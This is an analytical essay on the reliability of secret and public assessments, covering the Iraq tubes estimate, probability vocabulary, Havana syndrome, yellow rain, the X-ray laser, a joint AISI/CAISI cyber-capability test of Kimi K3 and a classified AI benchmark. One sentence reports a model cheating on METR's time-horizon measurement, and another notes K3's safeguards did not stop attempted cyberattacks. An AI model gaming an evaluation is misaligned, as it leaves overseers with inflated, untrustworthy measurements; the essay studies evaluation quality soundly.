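Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. It would have said so whether or not this was true, so the statement was almost no evidence either way. CIA and army analysts called it a cover story and counted it as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Some of the difficulties the analysts raised were real. Iraq had asked for tubes made to much finer tolerances than it had used in its rockets before, which puzzled the investigators who searched Iraq after the war. They concluded that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, or to look busy to a demanding boss. The Energy Department told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often ask for more precision than they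 need.

In the estimate, the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the agency that studies satellite images favoured centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research favoured rockets. Two of the agencies in this four-to-two majority added hardly any evidence, because intercepted messages had been of little use on the nuclear question and the satellite images showed little beyond some construction.

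The count of agencies on the wider question was even more misleading. The Energy Department, which had the most nuclear expertise, rejected the main evidence for a revived nuclear programme but accepted the conclusion because of other purchases, such as magnets, and reports that Iraq was reassembling its nuclear scientists. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both the main evidence and the conclusion. A reader who looked only at the conclusion saw a nearly unanimous judgment and could not tell that the Energy Department disputed the majority's best argument.

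### Judgments built on judgments

Each year's assessment of Iraq was based partly on the last. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies were shocked to learn that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its programme secretly. In 1999 they admitted that they had no specific evidence that it had begun, and at the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps. When the tubes appeared a few months later, most analysts already believed in the programme and took them as the missing proof.

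The WMD Commission criticised analysts for turning the hypothesis that Iraq had hidden weapons into a presumption, so that they demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have them. It did not blame them for starting from the hypothesis. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its own report of July 2004, called the same habit "layering", meaning that analysts built on earlier judgments without carrying the doubts forward. If one step is 80% likely and the next is 80% likely given the first, the conclusion is 64% likely, but an analyst who treats the first step as settled will report 80%.

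Officials left out more of the doubt when they summarised the estimate. In the public version, released in October 2002, they wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" disagreed. The public could not tell that "some" included the government's centrifuge experts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials also played down the dissents in public. The senators found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes their finding that the estimate's conclusions were "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports.

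In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who weigh intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler, who led the British review, found that the committee had warned about the limits of its evidence and that the dossier had not made those warnings clear enough, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. The dossier's judgments went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them. Readers could therefore get a false impression even though each sentence had some support.

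The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence officials thought this referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so, and several newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases. Britain's foreign intelligence service later stopped trusting the chain of people who had passed the report on. Butler told reporters that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear", according to The Independent.

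Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied earlier mistakes for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that critics of the Iraq estimate expected too much from better methods. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme and was obstructing inspectors even though this did his country great harm, so he most likely still had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysts would have reached the same conclusion, but held it less firmly and told readers that it was based more on Iraq's past behaviour than on any recent discovery.

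Jervis is persuasive about the chemical and biological weapons, where the agencies could not easily have learned the truth. His argument works less well for the tubes, since the rocket's dimensions were on file and a fair comparison would have changed the agencies' conclusion as well as their confidence in it. The difference between "probably" and "certainly" also mattered in 2002, because politicians who would go to war over a 95% chance of hidden weapons might not do so over 65%.

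### Words for probability

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates, had noticed decades earlier that readers could not tell how sure his staff were. In 1951 they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but an official told him he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixing a range of numbers for each expression, but many colleagues disliked the idea and the CIA did not adopt it.

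After the Iraq estimate, Congress ordered the agencies to set common standards. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203, which since 2015 has given these meanings:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

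Analysts also state their confidence in a judgment, which is separate from the likelihood they assign to an event. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give one of them a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because a single fact about either man could change the estimate. Because readers mix up the two scales, ICD 203 forbids analysts to use both in one sentence.

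A table of meanings helps only if readers apply it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from climate change reports that used a similar scale. Readers tended to interpret the expressions of probability as closer to 50% than the scale specified, even when they could consult it. Their interpretations were closer to the scale when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

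ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) explains how officials check this. Two graders independently score a random sample of reports from 0 to 3 on each of the nine standards except accuracy, which they leave out because it is so hard to determine. They then agree on a mark, which a third person reviews. In 2010 a senior DIA official said that his agency's marks were steadily improving. The improvement shows that analysts had learned to write as the directive asks, but not whether they were right more often.

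### Trials and forecasting records

The best-known method for comparing explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest serious conflicts. A row for the dimensions of Iraq's rocket might well have forced the CIA to face the problem with its centrifuge theory.

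Trials of the method have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it made people less inclined to favour their first guess, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues asked intelligence analysts to judge the probability that a person belonged to each of several groups. Analysts who had just trained in the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but slightly less accurate than those without the training. The researchers got much better answers by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts.

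Heuer's table also doesn't protect against evidence with a shared origin unless the analyst looks for one. The almost 100 reports from Curveball could each fill a separate row, even though they all came from one source.

Another way to improve judgment is to keep score. A common measure squares the distance between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

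score = (probability − outcome)², averaged over all forecasts

A lower Brier score is better. For events that happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% averages 0.24, and one who always says 90% averages 0.33. The score therefore rewards forecasters for stating the doubt they actually have.

Mandel and Alan Barnes applied this kind of scoring to 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa, and published the results in 2014. The analysts did well, failing to expect an event about 5% of the time and wrongly expecting one about 7% of the time, according to Riehle. Barnes had been in charge of the analysts, but two outside experts decided what had happened. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on harder questions and those most important for policy. General advice to hedge more, an easy lesson to draw from Iraq, would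 have made their forecasts worse.

The Canadian result does not carry over directly to disputed capabilities. Most of the forecasts were about political events that soon happened or didn't, so the analysts could learn from their mistakes. Whether a foreign state has a secret weapon may remain unknown for decades. Only about 80% of the Canadian forecasts were clear enough to score, and other agencies have had more trouble. In 1951 British officials reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions and counted 25 right, three wrong and eight still undecided. They admitted phrasing some so loosely that they left themselves a wide margin of error. They had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South, which a score based only on written forecasts would leave out.

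### Havana syndrome

The American agencies have had to apply the new vocabulary to a case that is still unresolved. In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began to report sudden headaches, dizziness and other symptoms, some of them severe and lasting. Colleagues elsewhere later reported similar incidents. Many of those affected suspected that a foreign state, probably Russia, had used a device that emits pulses of radio energy.

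In 2020 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that directed, pulsed radio energy was the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered, especially for patients with the most distinctive early symptoms. An explanation can be the most plausible of those considered and still probably be wrong, which readers can easily miss. If an assessor gives four explanations probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the first is the most plausible, but it is still "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale.

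Seven agencies took part in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023). Five thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. The other two thought it "unlikely", with low confidence. The assessment gives likelihood and confidence for these two in a single sentence, which ICD 203 prohibits. On the directive's scale, the two groups' estimates together run from 5% to 45%.

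The agencies also admitted to something like the layering in the Iraq estimate. Early medical studies that reported a new syndrome resembling brain injury were central to the theory that somebody was attacking American staff. Other researchers then found weaknesses in those studies, and JASON saw no consistent set of injuries in early data from the National Institutes of Health. By then, agencies had spent years looking for an attacker, partly because of the early studies.

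By January 2025 the disagreement had grown. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), five agencies still thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible. One now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of the people affected. Another saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but still thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents. Both had low confidence in their new judgments, which they had reached because of reports that foreign research on directed energy was progressing.

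The agencies judged whether a device existed separately from whether it had been used, so readers could see what they disagreed about. One of the two dissenting agencies rated it "likely" that a foreign actor had a radio-frequency weapon able to cause some of the symptoms. This seems to be the agency that gave even odds on its use. If so, the midpoints of the two ranges imply about a three in four chance that a state with such a weapon had used it on Americans (50 ÷ 67.5). Evidence of research progress does little to support such a large assumption about intentions.

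The five-to-two split among the agencies is no better a guide here than the vote on the tubes was. All seven were judging much the same evidence, so the five in the majority were not independent sources. The published version also withheld the agencies' names, so readers cannot tell whether a dissenter had special knowledge of radio weapons, as the Energy Department had of centrifuges.

In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that her office told the agencies the drafters had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other interpretations and used an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that relied on "absence of evidence".

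The last accusation would be serious if true, because finding nothing means little when officials have restricted the search. The agencies had conceded that they could not examine every place where someone fell ill. But in 2023 they also wrote that in some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of an adversary, which is stronger evidence than a general lack of reports. Unethical treatment of patients in the medical study would not by itself make the results wrong, though it might have affected who agreed to take part.

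Withdrawing an assessment does not show that the opposite is true, and Gabbard's office gave no new probability. Lillis reports that the government had also spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. Some officials believe similar technology caused some of the injuries. The device may help researchers learn whether such pulses can cause this kind of harm, but the government's possession of it is not evidence that anyone used a similar device against a diplomat.

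*Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) reports that in July the Pentagon announced it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected. The Pentagon also renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. The payments do not imply that there was an attack, since the agencies had always accepted that the symptoms were real. The new name may only describe what the team studies, but it also puts directed energy, one of the disputed explanations, on every paper the team will write.

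### Kimi K3 and independent confirmation

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. A week later, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's cyber skills.

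*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. On AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

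This result does not refute Moonshot's claim, which was about general ability. It is convincing evidence of how the models rank on cyber skills, because two different kinds of test, an exploit benchmark and a simulated network, gave the same order. The gap between K3 and the American leaders is also much too wide to be due to chance. The smaller gap between K3 and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in June.

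Two governments put their names to the assessment, but they made one measurement between them. A mistake in the shared set-up would have misled both. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the errors of different tests have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For *n* equally reliable tests:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between tests is 0.5, two tests count as 1.3 independent ones, ten count as 1.8, and any larger number still counts as fewer than two.

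A second assessor needs its own tasks to reduce the correlation. All 41 tasks in ExploitBench concern flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model that knew little about V8 could fail most of them for that one reason, so the tasks are not independent trials even within the benchmark.

The second assessor also needs to do its own elicitation. AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they capped each attempt on the range at 100 million tokens. Another team with different tools or a larger budget might get better results from the model. The results show some sign of this, since K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, and it would be hard to tell from its average of 17 steps that it could finish.

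Scoring has to be separate too, because two teams that use the same automatic marker will share its mistakes. The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the model does, as it did when METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating.

AISI and CAISI were open about most of these limits. They called the assessment preliminary and gave K3's overall cyber rating a wider margin of error than other models', explaining that they had calculated it from ExploitBench alone. The rating is therefore the benchmark result on a different scale, not further evidence that K3 is behind. The line under the headline of Shen's article left out most of this and compared K3's "overall score" of 32.2% with the American average. That score was "overall" only in that it covered all 41 tasks in one benchmark.

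## What secrecy does to an assessment

Readers could judge the limits of the Kimi K3 assessment because AISI and CAISI published them. Governments keep most such assessments at least partly secret. They may hide the evidence (the samples, readings and reports), the method (the tests and the rules for scoring them) or the verdict.

| What is secret | What the secrecy protects | Errors that outsiders cannot catch |
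|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Agents, intercepted messages, companies' confidential information | Contaminated samples, missing negative results, several reports with one origin |
| Method | Test questions, and the limits of what the assessor can detect | A badly chosen threshold, weak elicitation, mistakes in scoring |
| Verdict | Surprise, and weaknesses that an enemy could use | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence or is out of date |

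A government that publishes part of its evidence can mislead people more than one that publishes nothing. Suppose a laboratory's test detects a poison 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 5% of the time when it isn't. If the laboratory tests one sample, a positive result is 18 times as likely when the poison is present as when it is absent (90 ÷ 5). But suppose the laboratory tested ten samples from one alleged attack, and the government would announce any positive result and withhold the rest. Ten clean samples give at least one false positive 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and ten poisoned ones almost always give a positive. The announcement is then only about 2.5 times as likely if the samples are poisoned as if they are clean, and outsiders can't work this out unless they know how many samples the laboratory tested.

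### Yellow rain

In a speech on 13 September 1981, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with mycotoxins, which are fungal poisons (Tucker, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, 2001). He sent Congress a detailed report the following March. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts that he accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of using toxins against Hmong resistance fighters and villages in Laos and against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. According to Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, Haig wrote that most of the attacks came from aircraft spraying a yellowish substance that "fell like rain". Refugees described the attacks and handed in samples, and American laboratories reported finding trichothecenes, a type of mycotoxin, in some of them.

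The samples also contained a great deal of pollen, which American investigators suggested the Soviets were using to carry the toxins. In *Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton et al., 1983), Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and three colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were droppings from honey bees, which eat pollen and defecate in flight. The spots from one alleged attack averaged 3.2 mm across, compared with 3.3 mm for the droppings of an Asian honey bee, and both contained occasional bee hairs. Nobody had recovered a shell or rocket from any of the more than 100 alleged attacks.

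The toxin results were weaker than they had sounded. Six environmental samples from alleged attack sites had tested positive, but about 60 others from such sites had tested negative, as had all 16 control samples from elsewhere. If the toxins had been equally common everywhere, all six positives would still have come from the alleged attack sites about a quarter of the time.

The blood tests had a similar problem. Laboratories had reported toxins in 20 alleged victims, but the government had not published how many others tested negative. Most of the blood samples containing one toxin, T2, were taken one to ten weeks after an alleged attack, although animal studies suggested that half of any T2 in the blood disappears within a few hours. If the half-life is six hours, about one part in 270 million would remain after a week. Ashton and colleagues thought it more likely that the refugees had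 recently eaten mouldy food.

Joseph Rosen, a chemist who had analysed a sample for ABC News, objected that it seemed to contain polyethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that bees do not make. Ashton and colleagues replied that the sample had passed through several hands before it reached him, and that manufacturers used the chemical in common products such as treated paper. Analyses of the government's own samples had not reported the chemical. Members of Meselson's group later went to Thailand, where a five-minute yellow shower left about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover. The newspaper report *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces* adds that an unnamed State Department official then conceded that bees might account for some of the samples.

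Scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, had noticed the pollen in January 1982, two months before Haig's report to Congress. Meselson described their findings in a letter after visiting them. They believed the samples were bee droppings and could not confirm the American reports of toxins in either environmental or medical samples. They ran blank tests before and after each analysis to catch contamination, which they thought might explain the American results. They had reported all this to the defence ministry's scientific adviser and more senior officials, but the government did not publish the report at the time.

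Porton Down's null results would have been valuable if published. The laboratory had a sensitive method and belonged to an ally with no wish to clear the Soviet Union. Toxins might have broken down before the samples reached Britain, but other scientists could have investigated that if they had known about the results. For years, Meselson and his colleagues had to argue against the American government without being able to cite these findings from its closest ally.

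The charge still has defenders. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed many declassified documents and concluded that they strongly supported the use of chemical or biological weapons in the region, though not definitively. Some Hmong survivors also object that bee droppings don't explain the sickness and deaths they witnessed, which Meselson attributes to natural disease. His explanation of the yellow spots is convincing, and the case for fungal toxins is poor. An attack with some other chemical is harder to exclude, and the scientists at Porton Down did not try to.

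### The X-ray laser

Critics of the yellow rain verdict could at least read it and attack it, but almost nobody outside a classified programme could read the verdicts that American officials received on a new weapon during the 1980s. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory was trying to develop the weapon, a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal rods. The bomb's radiation would make the rods emit beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed them, and those beams might destroy Soviet missiles thousands of kilometres away.

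The beam from a rod spreads at an angle of roughly the rod's width divided by its length. A rod five metres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide would light up a circle about 20 metres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. The laser had to be extremely bright to do damage over that area, so the programme depended on measurements of brightness in underground nuclear tests.

In December 1983 Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its "engineering phase". Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this was badly wrong because the scientists were still trying to establish the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, refused to let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a more advanced, desk-sized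 version might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel blocked that too. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985, and the public did not learn of the letters until 1987.

Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, found that beryllium mirrors in the measuring instruments could glow under the bomb's radiation, which made the laser seem brighter than it was. Secret review can therefore work when a competitor sees the data. The MAUD Committee had also reached a sound judgment in secret. The X-ray laser's critics inside the programme had the right information too, but they could not get it to the officials who had read Teller's letters. Outside physicists might have warned those officials, but like the physicists Elf kept away from the oil-sniffing aircraft, they didn't know what to question.

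### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, used secret evidence in a public assessment of lasers and particle beams for missile defence. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate and laser physicist, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group. The government gave the group classified briefings and then spent about seven months checking its report for secrets. The society released the report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, in April 1987.

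The group found that every candidate weapon needed its power and beam quality to improve at least a hundredfold before it could be seriously considered for missile defence. Excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least a ten-thousandfold improvement. The group could publish little about the X-ray laser, but it wrote that scientists still had to confirm many of the laser's physical principles. It expected that it would take ten or more years of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether the candidate weapons could work.

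Readers could work out what these gaps meant from ordinary physics. For a laser with a good beam,

intensity at the target ∝ power × (mirror width ÷ (wavelength × distance))²

A laser with a hundredth of the power needed to destroy a missile at 2,000 kilometres would have to come within 200 kilometres of it, or use a mirror ten times as wide. These figures would not help a foreign engineer build the weapon, because an engineer can know that a laser is 100 times too weak without knowing how to make it stronger.

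The Pentagon's missile defence office called the conclusions too pessimistic, and other supporters of the programme disputed some of the calculations. Both had to argue about particular numbers, which other physicists could check. The group could write such a report because its members had access to the secrets and did not work for the programme's managers. Some proposals for outside assessors of AI would copy this arrangement.

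### Executive Order 14409

The American government has made part of its AI testing secret. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, 60 days to develop the benchmark, and required the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director and other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

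A company that joins the order's voluntary scheme can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The government also helps to choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model next. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that only the access is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). The order does not authorise a licensing requirement, but a secret label could affect a company if officials or customers act on it.

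The order does not define the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if it defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. If the threshold is secret, the public will find it hard to tell whether the definition is too narrow.

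### What CAISI still publishes

In early June, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources linked the decision to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

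Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its findings and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on publication. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had refused to publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

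By then CAISI was publishing again. It released a 21-page assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later, and it has since assessed GLM-5.3. NIST also lists new guidance on measuring uplift and on preparing for incidents during training and testing. All the model assessments listed since June are of Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the pause, or they may never have meant it to cover Chinese models.

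The June instruction can't be the whole reason, because the centre had published little about individual American models for some time. The last such assessment on the list, a joint test with the British institute, dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. American models now appear mainly as a standard of comparison. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave the average scores of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Readers can tell roughly how far Kimi K3 trails the leaders, but can't check whether the testers chose the right leaders or got the best performance from each.

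### The August framework

The White House finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) put the group's case that the government was choosing, without any oversight, which companies could release their products. That overstates what the order permits, since a developer may legally release a model without joining the scheme. But without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell how voluntary the scheme is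 in practice.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government reached an agreement with the group in September but declined to release the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long. The officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some records contained companies' confidential information.

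Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the letter. Twenty-eight of the 30 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government seems to have been clearing partners before it had settled the written rules. The index does not name the companies or models involved.

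### The case for a classified benchmark

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. Leaked questions can inflate scores, as they do on any public test, and a developer who wants to avoid the label could train a model to fail those tasks. Attackers could also learn from a cyber benchmark, especially one that includes unpatched flaws. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

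A published verdict can also help criminals. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, revealed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The harm was probably small, because Moonshot was about to publish the weights and anyone could then have found this out by testing the model. The harm could be greater for an unreleased model, because thieves would learn from the result which model was worth stealing.

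Hickok objects that nobody outside the government will know what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Many people who defend power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks will not see the results either. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts can review the records. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a crash test does not make cars more dangerous, but it does apply to the rules officials use to decide.

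The NSA could keep the benchmark's questions secret and still publish the number of tasks, the computing budget for each attempt, how well human experts did, and the kind of attack that a covered model must be able to carry out. Developers would learn roughly where the threshold was, but would find it hard to aim just below it without the questions. Outsiders could notice if the budget was too small to bring out a model's skills, so that the test missed capable models, or if the tasks were so easy that harmless models qualified.

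UK AISI already works in roughly this way. When it compared open-weight models with closed ones in July 2026, it named the open models, described its two kinds of test and gave the results, but did not publish the tasks. In its report on Zero Energy, it disclosed the faulty router and the disabled credential protection, so readers could judge how far to trust the result. It has been more guarded about chemistry and biology, where a detailed account of what a model got right could be dangerous.

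AISI still chooses which results to publish. Its July comparison drew on internal tests from 2025, and readers can't know how many other tests it has run or what they found. The missing negative blood tests left the same gap in the yellow rain case. AISI could narrow this gap by publishing a list of its unpublished tests, with a date and a general description of each, much as the American government had to do for the 30 records it withheld.

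## Whether the assessor can resist pressure

A list of unpublished tests would help outsiders only if the assessor's superiors let it be published. Nobody can measure an official's courage in advance, but outsiders can check who appoints and dismisses the head of a testing body, who pays for its work, who can block publication of its findings, and whether anyone has to act on them. A body that does badly on all these points may still reach the right answer, but its superiors have more ways to suppress it.

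Pressure to withhold criticism weakens an assessor's silence as a sign of approval more than it weakens the criticism still published. Suppose a laboratory finds fault with 90% of bad products and 5% of good ones. If it publishes every finding, its silence about a tested product cuts the odds that the product is bad by a factor of 9.5 (95 ÷ 10). If a minister suppresses half the adverse findings, the laboratory stays silent about 55% of bad products and 97.5% of good ones, so its silence cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.8. A published adverse finding is still 18 times as likely for a bad product as for a good one, so readers can continue to trust it.

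### The battery additive AD-X2

The US National Bureau of Standards had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1948 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began pressing it to make an exception for his powder, AD-X2, which he said could revive dead batteries. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, says chemists found little in the powder except sodium and magnesium sulfates, which the bureau already considered useless. But Ritchie had many satisfied customers, including battery technicians in the armed forces, and he urged his distributors to write to their senators. Twenty-nine members of Congress had contacted the bureau by early 1952, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

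The customers were probably telling the truth about their batteries. When a lead-acid battery is left discharged for a long time, hard crystals form on its plates and it will barely take a charge. Slow, repeated charging often restores it. Ritchie instructed customers to charge their batteries slowly, so many would have recovered without the powder.

Allen Astin, the bureau's new director, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the test. Ritchie inspected a batch of old batteries and approved 32. Astin used a table of random numbers to choose half of them for treatment and kept the key to himself. The staff took no readings before charging began. The powder makes battery acid slightly denser, so comparing early and later readings could have revealed which batteries had been treated. Ritchie sent an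 observer to watch. After the charge, the staff took ten batteries apart, and nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates without knowing which had received the powder. The staff discharged the other 22 to measure their output.

The judges could not tell the treated plates from the untreated ones. The treated batteries delivered 208 watt-hours on average and the untreated ones 206, a difference that chance could easily explain. At the heavy current needed to start an engine, the treated batteries delivered about 5% less than the untreated ones, a difference too consistent to be chance.

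Ritchie rejected the result because the bureau had changed his procedure. He had wanted the staff to replace some acid with water whenever its density rose above 1.280 times that of water. The bureau objected that the powder itself raised the density, so treated batteries might get more water than untreated ones. Astin thought they had agreed on a limit of 1.325, but nobody had written it down. By the end of the charge, the average density in most of the batteries was about 1.31, so Ritchie's limit would have applied widely, while the bureau's was never reached. The change therefore did affect the test, but Ritchie gave no good reason why it would have hidden a benefit from the powder. The bureau's later tests, which used other batteries and different strengths of acid, also found no useful benefit.

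In December 1952 the Senate's small business committee announced a rival result. At its request, Harold Weber and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compared treated and untreated batteries and found several differences. In a commentary included in the committee's press release, Keith Laidler, a chemist who had been Ritchie's consultant, wrote that the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. But Weber's group had drawn no conclusion about commercial value in its report, and the press release left out one MIT scientist's comment that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use.

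The MIT scientists had used very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. The bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. An ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect. The MIT scientists had shown at most that an effect existed, but the senators' staff had announced that the product was usable.

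### The dismissal of Allen Astin

Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in January 1953 and put the bureau under an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a pen company. In February the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". At Weeks's request, it suspended the returns after three days. On 4 March Sheaffer told the bureau to stop giving the public any information about battery additives, and on 24 March he told Astin that the secretary wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks complained to the Senate committee that the bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place".

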